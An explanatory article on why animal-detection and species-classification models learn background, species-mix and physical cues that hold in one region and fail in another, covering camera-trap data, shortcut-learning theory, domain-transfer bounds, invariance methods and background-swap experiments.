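# Animal detection cues that hold in one region and fail in another

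## What makes a detection cue regional

Software that finds or names animals in images can work well in the places its training images came from and poorly elsewhere. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018) found that a species classifier made roughly twice as many errors at cameras that had supplied none of its training images. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), Volvo's engineers in Australia found that their system incorrectly estimated the distance to a kangaroo in mid-hop.

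A cue is any feature of the input that a model uses to reach its output, such as the shape of an ear, the bush behind the animal, or the height of the animal's feet in the picture. A cue is regional if its link to the right answer holds in one region and weakens or reverses in another. A region can be as small as one camera's view or as large as a continent. Failures in a new place can also have other causes, such as darker pictures or more distant animals, which would make detection hard anywhere.

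### Camera traps, detectors and classifiers

Much of the evidence comes from camera traps, fixed cameras in the field that take pictures when they sense heat or motion. Most use a passive infrared sensor. According to *An improved camera trap for amphibians, reptiles, small mammals, and large invertebrates*, heat-sensitive crystals in the sensor respond to a change in infrared radiation between an object and its background, and an animal must typically be 2.7 °C warmer than its surroundings and moving across the sensor's view to trigger it. Most such sensors miss some of the animals that pass, according to *A Smart Camera Trap for Detection of Endotherms and Ectotherms*. Wind or warm air rising from the ground can also trigger them when no animal is present. At the sites Beery and colleagues studied, each trigger produced one to five pictures about a second apart, and biologists came once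 a month to change the batteries and collect the memory cards.

A camera trap stays in one place, so all its pictures share a background. No photographer chooses the subjects, so the pictures show whatever lives nearby, and some species appear far more often than others. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 546 camera traps and found that the two most common classes made up about 71% of a camera's images on average. At a camera like that, the background alone is enough for a decent guess at the species.

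A detector finds where an animal is in a camera-trap image, usually by drawing a box around it. A classifier names the species, either from the whole image or from the crop inside the box. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed joining one general detector, meant for use anywhere, to a classifier that each project trains on its own species. The detector discards the empty frames, which the paper puts at about 70% of camera-trap images, and the classifier then works mostly on animal pixels. Such two-stage systems are now common. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes finding the animal as comparatively easy and transferable, and naming it as harder and region-specific. Crops still contain some background. A box around a deer includes the grass between its legs, and Jeon and colleagues enlarged every box by 50% to keep some of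 the context.

### How a site becomes a cue

A developer trains a classifier by running labelled images through it and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors on those images. The label names the species but doesn't mark which pixels belong to the animal, so training strengthens any pattern that lowers the error, whether it is on a coyote or behind it. According to *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), the most common hypothesis is that models come to rely on unreliable patterns, such as those in the background, when the reliable features only partly predict the label. For example, the body of a medium-sized carnivore in a blurred night picture may not be enough to identify the species, so the model may come to use the background as well.

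The developer then tests the model on images kept out of training. If those images are chosen at random, they come from the same cameras as the training images and often from the same burst. The second frame of a passing coyote may be in the training set and the third in the test set. A model that had memorised which bush goes with which species would score well. The score therefore predicts accuracy well for more pictures from the same cameras, but poorly for pictures from a new camera. Fergus cites a result in which the best classifier that Schneider and colleagues trained on images from Canadian parks was right 95.6% of the time at the training locations and 68.7% at unseen ones.

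The remedy is to split the data by camera. Beery and colleagues took 20 sites in the American Southwest and randomly set aside nine as unseen sites, which supplied no training images. They used one more site for tuning. The other ten were the seen sites, where they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have put different seasons, with different vegetation and animals, in the training and test sets. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift (any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on), also splits by camera. It covers 323 cameras in several countries and keeps each burst of pictures on one side of the split.

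Test images can overlap with the training data even when they come from a separate project. Fergus found that 1,039 of 21,640 candidate test images of British wildlife were already in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one.

### A definition

Let c be a cue and y the right answer, which may be a species or a distance. Write P_A(y | c) for the probability of y given c in region A, where the model trained, and P_B(y | c) for the same probability in region B, where someone uses it. The cue is regional between A and B when

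P_A(y | c) ≠ P_B(y | c).

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the standard example of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. Pasture predicts "cow", but that cue fails when a cow is on sand. The paper treats a correlation as spurious if it is unstable in this way. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this idea with a stricter definition, under which any single feature that predicts the label on its own is spurious. The stricter definition would count both a coyote's muzzle and the scrub behind it as spurious, so the definition based on stability is more useful here.

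The link between cue and answer can change in two ways, which Bayes' rule separates. For bobcat and coyote,

P(bobcat | c) / P(coyote | c) = [P(c | bobcat) / P(c | coyote)] × [P(bobcat) / P(coyote)].

How strongly a cue points to a bobcat rather than a coyote depends on how much more often the cue appears with bobcats than with coyotes, and on how common bobcats are relative to coyotes. Even a cue on the animal's own body can therefore be less reliable in some regions. Tufted ears may appear on the same share of bobcats everywhere and still point to a bobcat less strongly where bobcats are rare.

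The definition also deliberately excludes failures caused only by a change in how often an attribute occurs. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes this kind of change, which includes the appearance of attributes absent from training, from a change in how an attribute relates to the label. If a model trained without snow fails on its first snowy picture, it has failed in a new place, but no learned link between snow and a species has stopped holding. Such a model may also succeed. The 2019 detector of Beery and colleagues had trained on no camera-trap images with snow and still performed very well on snowy ones from Idaho.

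### Three sources

Background and lighting are the most obvious sources of regional cues. Sites differ in vegetation, camera angle, colour and equipment. In the examples that Beery and colleagues show, two cameras lit the animals with infrared and a third used a white flash. If most of the training pictures of bobcats came from the camera with the white flash, the tint of the picture would become a cue for bobcats that fails at cameras that use infrared.

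Species mix, meaning which species occur at a place and how often each appears, acts through the second factor in the equation. In the extreme case, a species is absent from training, and the classifier can only give it a wrong name or a broad one. DeepFaune, a French consortium's classifier, labels any squirrel "squirrel" and has no class for curlew, as Fergus points out. In Britain, that label hides the difference between the protected red squirrel and the invasive grey. Filtering predictions by location can partly correct for differences in species mix. SpeciesNet, a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels, filters by the country where the camera took the picture, according to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026). This filter can rule out animals that do not live in the country, but it does not correct for a misleading background or for a species that is common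 in one valley and rare in the next.

The third source is physical regularity, such as gait or contact with the ground. On level ground, the lower an animal's feet are in the picture, the nearer the animal is. Foot height is therefore a good cue to distance wherever animals walk, and Entrepreneur reports that Volvo's cars used the ground as their reference for distance. The geometry is the same in Australia as in Sweden, but the cue fails more often in Australia because kangaroos hop, which lifts all their feet off the ground.

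Usually several of these change together. *WILDS* lists illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of species as varying from one camera trap to another. Jeon and colleagues found that backgrounds and species mix also changed at fixed sites between consecutive periods, usually of about a month. Accuracy can also be low without any shift. The same team took BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biology (a model pretrained on very broad data), trained it further on labelled images from every period at a camera, and tested it on other images from those periods. At 214 of the 546 cameras it did worse than the unmodified model, which they attribute largely to scarce and imbalanced training data. Low accuracy at a new site is therefore not enough to identify which of these causes is responsible.

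### A worked example: bobcat or coyote

Suppose a night picture shows an animal in front of a certain kind of scrub. Its body shape favours bobcat over coyote by 3 to 1. At the training sites, coyotes outnumber bobcats 9 to 1 in pictures with this scrub, which already accounts for how common each species is there. If shape and scrub are independent given the species, the odds of bobcat to coyote are 3/1 × 1/9 = 1/3, and the model classifies the animal as a coyote, at odds of 3 to 1.

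In another region, the same scrub favors bobcat over coyote 9 to 1. The correct odds there are 3 × 9, or 27 to 1 for bobcat. The model still uses the old factor of 1/9, so its odds are 3 × 1/9, or 3 to 1 for coyote. The table also includes a region where the scrub is not linked to either species.

| Scrub goes with | Right odds | Model's odds | Chance that "coyote" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote, 9 to 1 (training region) | Coyote, 3 to 1 | Coyote, 3 to 1 | 75% |
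| Neither | Bobcat, 3 to 1 | Coyote, 3 to 1 | 25% |
| Bobcat, 9 to 1 | Bobcat, 27 to 1 | Coyote, 3 to 1 | about 4% |

Using the scrub as a cue made sense at the training sites. A model that used only the animal's body would have labeled this picture a bobcat, and that answer would have been wrong three times in four at those sites.

The same holds over a whole set of pictures. Suppose the two species are equally common, a second background goes with bobcat 9 to 1, and body shape points to the right species three times in four. A model that combines both cues always follows the background, because odds of 9 to 1 outweigh shape's 3 to 1, and it is right on 90% of pictures from the home region. A model that uses only shape is right on 75%. In a region where both backgrounds reverse, the combined model falls to 10% and the shape-only model stays at 75%. A developer who chose between them using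 held-out pictures from the home region would pick the wrong model for the other region.

In *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024) built a system that also multiplies evidence from the animal's pixels by a prior from the background or from the location and date. The system identifies individual lynx rather than species, but the results show a similar pattern. A model that received only the background identified the right lynx, out of 103, in 27.1% of images. At locations where that lynx had not appeared in training, it did so in 3.5%.

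### What each kind of evidence can show

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, for one class of problems, that if a spurious feature behaves identically in every training environment, no amount of data will distinguish it from the stable features. If the scrub went with coyote 9 to 1 at every training site, nothing in the images would show that it was a less reliable cue than the animal's body. An experiment is needed to find out whether a particular classifier relies on the scrub.

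A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a simple test in which a model trains only on red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, then is tested on shapes and colours that vary independently. This is harder to arrange with wild animals. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each video of a chimpanzee with an empty video from the same camera. Models trained only on the empty videos reached at least 65% of the score of normal models, which see the chimpanzees, at recognising what the chimpanzees were doing. The background therefore contains much of the information needed for the task, but normal models may not rely on it, since they could get the same information from the animal. To test whether they do, an experimenter has to change the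 background in a normal model's input and see whether its output changes.

Testing a model at unseen sites measures how much performance a user would lose there. On its camera-trap benchmark, *WILDS* reports a macro-F1 of 47.0 at seen sites and 31.0 at unseen ones. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each species, then averages across species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The sites differ in many ways, and *WILDS* only tentatively suggests that the model had associated certain species with certain places. Showing that one cue caused the loss requires a controlled experiment on the same model.

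A case report, such as the one about Volvo and the kangaroos, shows that a real product had a problem outside the laboratory, sometimes one that nobody had thought to test for. It seldom includes a failure rate or the sensor data, and its explanation often comes from the manufacturer.

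## Theory: why training picks up regional cues and what can be known in advance

Developers usually pool all their labelled images and train the model to minimise its average error on them, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The average doesn't depend on where each image came from, so using any cue that helps predict the label lowers the error, including the scrub behind a coyote.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call the outcome shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from the training images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on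 new pictures of the same kind, but when the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the rule the developer wanted. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut.

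One of the medical examples Geirhos and colleagues give resembles the camera-trap problem. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on the hospital's pneumonia rate. Similarly, a camera-trap classifier can recognise a location from the camera's fixed view and base its predictions on the local species mix. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that larger datasets do not remove the opportunity for such shortcuts. Cows graze on grass, for example, so most additional pictures of cows will also show grass.

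### When the animal's shape would be enough

In the bobcat example, body shape was right only three times in four, so ignoring the background would have lowered accuracy in the home region. That cannot explain why a model uses the background in a clear daylight picture of a cow. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this easier case, in which shape predicts the label perfectly. In their set-up, a linear boundary separates the classes, and the background takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. They proved that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which lowers the error in small steps, can still use the background.

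One reason training picks up background cues is that they let a classifier use smaller weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and long training tends towards the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. On standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating the classes took larger weights as the number of images grew. They suspect this is because larger sets contain more odd examples. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cows and camels stand on their usual ground. A classifier that uses only shape needs weights large enough to separate all 100. If it also uses ground colour to separate the 95, it needs shape only for the other five, which takes much smaller weights.

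Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. When r is 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8. An image that scores 1 on its usual background then scores −0.6 or lower on the other background, and a negative score means the classifier got the image wrong. When r is 1, the upper limit is zero and the classifier ignores the background.

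The other reason a classifier relies on the background is that training stops. Suppose that shape is a single number that always matches the label, and that the background matches it 90% of the time. Using the background then doesn't allow smaller weights, and a classifier trained forever would ignore it. But in the first steps, all images have about the same loss, so each weight moves in proportion to how well its feature matches the label on average. The background's weight therefore grows 0.8 times as fast as shape's (0.9 minus 0.1). Later steps reduce the background's share, but these steps get smaller as the error falls, so the share declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. To halve it, a developer would have to square the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

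Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this second effect in neural networks. They built a balanced training set in which every image appeared once with a helpful artificial cue and once with a misleading one. Then they copied the helpful versions until these outnumbered the misleading ones 10 to 1. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, even though the copies added no new images.

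Real networks are not linear, and they may also prefer a cue because it is simpler. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a two-layer network. In the task it studies, the right answer depends on whether two features match, so neither is useful alone. A third feature, the shortcut, gives the answer directly but is occasionally wrong. The network learns the shortcut first, and the stronger that feature becomes, the more it hinders learning of the other two. Accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong, even when there is enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof assumes that the shortcut is very rarely wrong. When it is wrong more often, preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without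 forgetting the shortcut.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, training on small random batches favours the correct features, while training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar also used random batches, though large ones, and training still favoured the shortcut. Small batches may help, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn the correct features.

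### A bound on the error in a new region

The most cited general result on how much worse a model can do elsewhere comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h trained in region A and used in region B, it is

error_B(h) ≤ error_A(h) + ½ d(A, B) + λ.

The first term is the model's error at home, which held-out images estimate well.

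The divergence d(A, B) measures how different the two regions' images are for the kind of model in use. Any two such models have one rate of disagreement on images from A and another on images from B. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of models. Calculating it requires no labels, and a developer can approximate it by training a separate classifier to tell A's images from B's.

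The last term, λ, is the lowest total error over both regions that any single model of that kind can achieve. If λ is large, no one model does well in both regions, and training in A can't be expected to produce a good model for B.

The table applies the bound to a choice between two rules, one based on the background and one based on body shape. In the first pair of rows, as in the earlier example, the shape rule is right 75% of the time everywhere, and the background rule is right 90% at home and 10% in the new region. In the second pair, the shape rule is right 98% of the time everywhere, and the background rule is right 90% at home and 85% in the new region.

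| New region | Rule | Error at home | ½ d | λ | Bound | Actual error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background reverses | Background | 10% | 40% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Background reverses | Shape | 25% | 40% | 50% | 115% | 25% |
| Background weakens a little | Background | 10% | 4.8% | 4% | 18.8% | 15% |
| Background weakens a little | Shape | 2% | 4.8% | 4% | 10.8% | 2% |

The bound is informative when the regions are similar and one rule works in both. When the background reverses, the bound on error is 100% or more, which tells us nothing because no model can exceed 100% error. The bound also wrongly ranks the background rule ahead of the other rule. The divergence and λ are the same for every model of a given kind, so the ranking depends only on error in the training region, where the background rule has the lower error.

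Unlabelled images from the new region don't solve this. Suppose the animals are too blurred for shape to help, so a model can only pair each of two backgrounds with one of two species, or reverse the pairing. Suppose also that each background appears in half the pictures in both regions, but the species swap backgrounds between regions. The divergence is zero because the pictures look the same, but λ is 100% because a pairing that is right in one region is wrong in the other. Only labels from the new region would reveal the swap, which also limits how well accuracy there can be predicted from images alone.

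Sampling error adds another term to the bound, which depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a kind of model is. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled images from each region, that term alone is about 2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Modern networks are usually far more flexible than that, so the bound is more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for estimating the error in B. Ben-David and colleagues also show that if training gives B's labelled images a weight α and A's a weight 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the error in B by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), a limit that falls as α rises.

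### Marking what differs between regions

The bound treats the difference between two regions as a single quantity. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead ask which of the processes that produced the data differ. They developed their method for carrying the results of an experiment from one population to another, and it applies to predictions as well. It starts from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. For a camera trap, a simple diagram has two paths:

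habitat → species → image

habitat → background → image

Scrub and forest hold different animals and look different, and an image shows both the animal and its background. A selection diagram of this setup includes a node S with an arrow to every variable whose process might differ between the two regions. Omitting an arrow assumes that the process is the same in both. Here S has no arrow to the image, so we assume that a bobcat on a given background looks the same in photographs from either region. That would be wrong if bobcats had a different coat in the new region or the cameras there were of another kind.

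| S points to | Meaning | Carries over | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | The regions have different shares of scrub and forest | P(species given habitat), P | P(habitat), and usually P(species given background) |
| Species | Different animals use the same habitat | P(habitat given background) | P(species given habitat), P(species given background) |
| Background | The same habitat looks different | P(species given habitat) | P, P(species given background) |

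In all three cases, P(image given species and background) carries over, but P(species given background), which a model learns when it uses the scrub as a cue, generally changes.

This holds even though habitat in the diagram affects which species is present, so the background carries real information about the species. Suppose coyotes make up 90% of the animals in scrub and 10% in forest, and bobcats make up the rest. Bare ground appears in 80% of scrub pictures and 20% of forest pictures. In the home region, half the pictures come from each habitat, and an animal on bare ground is a coyote 74% of the time. In a region where 90% of the pictures come from forest, that figure falls to 35%, although the mix of species within each habitat is the same.

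A developer could correct for this without a single labelled animal from the new region. The correction is

P_B(species | background) = Σ P_A(species | habitat) × P_B(habitat | background),

summed over habitats, and the last factor needs only the new region's share of each habitat, which a land-cover map might supply. Throwing the background away would also be safer than using it uncorrected, but it would waste real information. If S points to species instead, the map isn't enough, and someone has to survey which animals use which habitat.

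The right correction therefore depends on where S points, which the images may not show. At home, 50% of pictures have bare ground, and an animal on bare ground is a coyote 74% of the time. Suppose that 65% of the new region's pictures have bare ground. If the reason is more scrub, the coyote figure rises to 84%. If the shares of scrub and forest are unchanged and drought has bared the forest floor, it falls to 59%. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skill as a stand-in for age in two cities. If age isn't recorded, the same data fit two diagrams that need different formulas.

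### Looking for cues that stay stable across sites

A selection diagram requires someone to know what might differ between regions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes to learn this from differences among the training sites. It argues that shuffling images from all the sites together, as developers usually do, discards the evidence about which cues are stable. Suppose that cows stand on green pasture in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. Green is a strong cue for cow in both countries, but its best weight differs between them. A cow's shape should have the same best weight in both, and a model limited to such features would still recognise a cow on a beach.

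The method keeps the data in separate environments, such as one for each camera or country. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. With R_e for the error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

That is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty:

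minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + k × ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the slope ∇_w taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction and w only scales it. If rescaling the prediction would lower the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty grows. The constant k sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy.

A small example in the same paper shows what the method should find. One variable, X₁, helps to cause the outcome Y, and another, X₂, is an effect of Y. The noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables predicts better, but its weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Pooling the data leaves most of the weight on X₂, but the difference between the two environments shows that the cue is unstable.

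Such a small mismatch takes a lot of data to detect. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* derives the amount needed for a simplified model in which the environments shift the unstable features in enough different directions. The number of images needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far the unstable features differ between environments. Halving the difference quadruples the number of images, so a few very different sites can be more useful than many similar ones. The paper also argues that in some cases no practical algorithm can extract the answer even though the data contain it, assuming that a related search problem is hard.

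*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many training environments, such as sites, invariant risk minimization needs. In the paper's model, some features have a fixed link to the label, d_e others have links that vary by environment, and there is unlimited data from each of E environments. If the image is a linear function of the features, the method finds the best stable predictor when E is greater than d_e. With d_e environments or fewer, provided their patterns are not redundant, its best solution uses the varying features.

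This happens because several unstable cues can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose ground brightness points to coyote with strength 2 at one site and 1 at another, and greenness does so with strength 1 at the first and 2 at the second. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has strength 3 at both sites, so using it lowers the training error and incurs no penalty. A third site where both cues have strength −1 would show that the sum is unstable, because it would drop to −2. In general, each site adds one equation that the weights on the cues must satisfy, so d_e cues can be combined to look stable across up to d_e sites. Camera sites differ in so many ways that d_e is hard to estimate for a camera-trap project.

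Without the linear assumption, adding training sites may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data and nearly satisfies the penalty, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained model once the environment is different enough. Its accuracy can be close to zero where the varying cues reverse. Their proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. If the training sites cover nearly every kind of site where the model will be used, this failure doesn't arise, but ordinary training should then do about as well. Invariance methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training on standard benchmarks, including *WILDS*.

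Recent work has made the limits more exact. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives simulated examples with two features, where two different sets of features look stable across two environments and adding a third environment shows which set is right. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) concludes that only the smallest stable set matches the direct causes of the outcome, and only if the environments meet two further conditions. A developer of an animal detector might not want even that set. In the diagram above, the habitat is the direct cause of the species and the animal's body is an effect, so a search for direct causes would keep the habitat and drop the body.

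### What has to be assumed

Without assumptions about what may change between regions, training data cannot show whether a cue will hold in a new region. Scrub that goes with coyotes in the training images might still go with coyotes in one new region but go with bobcats in another. The training images are the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only those images will treat scrub the same way in both and be wrong in one. The same argument applies to body shape. A developer who is confident that a bobcat's ears look the same in the next valley is relying on knowledge of biology from outside the training data.

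Some assumptions concern what the training set covers. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) requires the training environments together to include every value of the features that determine the label, though not necessarily in the right proportions. It cites a proof that without such coverage, generalisation is impossible even in a simple linear case. A species or posture that appears at none of the training sites breaks this condition, however stable the other cues are.

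Weaker assumptions can still give a guarantee. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) use training data from several regions and a selection diagram to compute the worst error a given classifier could have in the new region. This limit also depends on which features the classifier uses, whereas the bound of Ben-David and colleagues adds the same allowance to every classifier's training-region error. In one of their examples, a classifier that uses an unstable feature has errors of 1% and 4% in the two training regions and 49% in the new one. Another uses only the direct causes of the label and has an error of 20% in every region. A third uses an effect of the label, produced by a process that is the same in every region, and has errors of 3% and 5% in the training regions and 4% in the new one. An animal's appearance is likewise an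 effect of its species, so it is a safe cue if the process that produces it is the same in every region.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a full diagram. It assumes that the distribution of an unobserved variable, such as habitat, may change in the new region, but that the label depends on the image and that variable in the same way everywhere. In the diagram, this means S points only to habitat. The training data then limit what the right predictions for the new region could be, without fully determining them, and the method looks for the model that performs best in the worst case within those limits. In a test on coloured digits where the link between colour and label reversed, it was right 76% of the time, while ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and several other methods were right about 10% of the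 time. The digits were built around one known cue, which suits the assumption. If different animals use the same habitat in the new region, S points to species, and the method's guarantee no longer holds because its assumption is false.

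## Controlled experiments that separate the animal from its background

The simplest way to test whether a trained model relies on the background is to keep the animal's pixels fixed and change the rest of the image, so that any change in the prediction comes from the background. The reverse design keeps the background and removes the animal. Pairing animals with random backgrounds, or with the backgrounds of other species, also simulates a new region where the link between animal and background has weakened or reversed.

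### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) applied this design to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted part of it into nine broad classes, seven of them animals, such as birds, fish and primates. They used a program to cut each animal or object out along its outline, then pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In one test set, the new background came from the same class, so a bird appeared on the background of another bird photograph. In a second set, it came from a random class.

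The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, after training on all of ImageNet or on the nine classes only.

| Training data | Original photographs | Background from same class | Background from random class | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

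Across all the networks they tested, the difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. They couldn't explain why ImageNet training helped. Finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and more images of the same classes barely changed it.

Pasted pictures have rough edges and traces of the old background, so a model may fail on them whatever the new background is. The same-class set measures this effect, since its pictures have the same flaws. The flaws matter a great deal, as the ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points when the new background still suited the class and only 6.0 more when it didn't. Comparing original photographs with random backgrounds would have attributed all 19.9 points to the background, about three times too many. The 6.0 figure may understate the background's effect, though, because the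 classes are so broad that a duck pasted into a woodpecker's forest can still count as having a background from the same class.

The same caution also applies to the paper's result that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images. Xiao and colleagues counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but got the version with a random background wrong, so the figure includes failures caused by the pasting.

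In the reverse experiment, networks trained and tested on backgrounds alone were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from the animal, because the hole left by removing it showed its size. A network trained only on cut-out objects still scored about 23% on pictures with the objects removed.

Choosing the worst background for each object had a much larger effect than choosing one at random. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph made a network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

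Training a network on images with random backgrounds largely removed its dependence on the background. It was 17.3 points more accurate than an ordinary network on random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate when every class appeared on the background of one particular other class. It was less accurate on the original photographs, as in the bobcat example, where ignoring the scrub lowered accuracy in the training region.

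### Waterbirds

Xiao's experiment relied on the link between animal and background already present in ImageNet. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) chose the strength of that link in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and labelled each one a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. For the training pictures, they pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto oceans and lakes and 95% of the landbirds onto forests, and gave the rest the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Every picture was made by pasting, so pasting alone can't explain a difference between the pairings.

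A ResNet-50 with standard training correctly classified 97.3% of test pictures on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four pairings of bird and background. The average is high despite this failure because it weights each pairing by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set.

The network classified every training picture correctly, so it may have memorised the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise such birds in general. Accuracy on the worst pairing of bird and background was 6.7% after one pass through the training data and 60.0% after 300 passes. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' theory that a classifier relies on the background early in training and corrects this slowly.

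Sagawa and colleagues also tried group DRO, which trains the model to reduce its error on whichever pairing currently has the highest error. Combined with early stopping, it raised accuracy on the worst pairing to 86.0%, with an average accuracy of 93.2%. The method needs a background label for every training picture and at least some examples of each pairing, so it can't be used to correct errors on coyotes away from scrub if the training data contains no such pictures.

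A model can also have learned to associate animals with backgrounds before the experiment. CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions, names an animal by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a vulture", so it can be used zero-shot, without labelled examples for the task. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% of the same birds on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had not trained on the 95-to-5 pairing, so it must have learned the association elsewhere, presumably from ordinary photographs of seabirds at sea.

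### Unedited photographs

Using real photographs also avoids the flaws of pasted pictures. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each kind, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the common group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the uncommon group. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs.

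The CLIP model used to choose the groups recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over all 45 kinds of animal, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. This 30-point drop is inflated because the groups were selected to produce it, so other models are a better guide. A larger CLIP model from OpenAI fell from 85.4% to 70.3%, and the best CLIP models lost between 9 and 11 points. The size of the training set made less difference than its quality. For one mid-sized model, going from 400 million to 2 billion pictures reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while a carefully filtered set reduced it to 14.4.

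Classifiers trained only on ImageNet lost between 7.7 and 20.3 points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that these classifiers were more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. But the photographs were chosen because a CLIP model failed on them, which tends to favour other kinds of model. *From What to How* (2025), which used a different set of misleading pictures, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

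CounterAnimal also lacks the main strength of a background swap, because its two groups show different individual animals. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. The photographs with uncommon backgrounds might therefore be harder even for a model that ignored the background.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested the effect of backgrounds by removing them. They used a segmentation model to divide each photograph into regions, then put one region on plain grey, cropped it and gave it to CLIP. The gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have disappeared if the background were the only cause.

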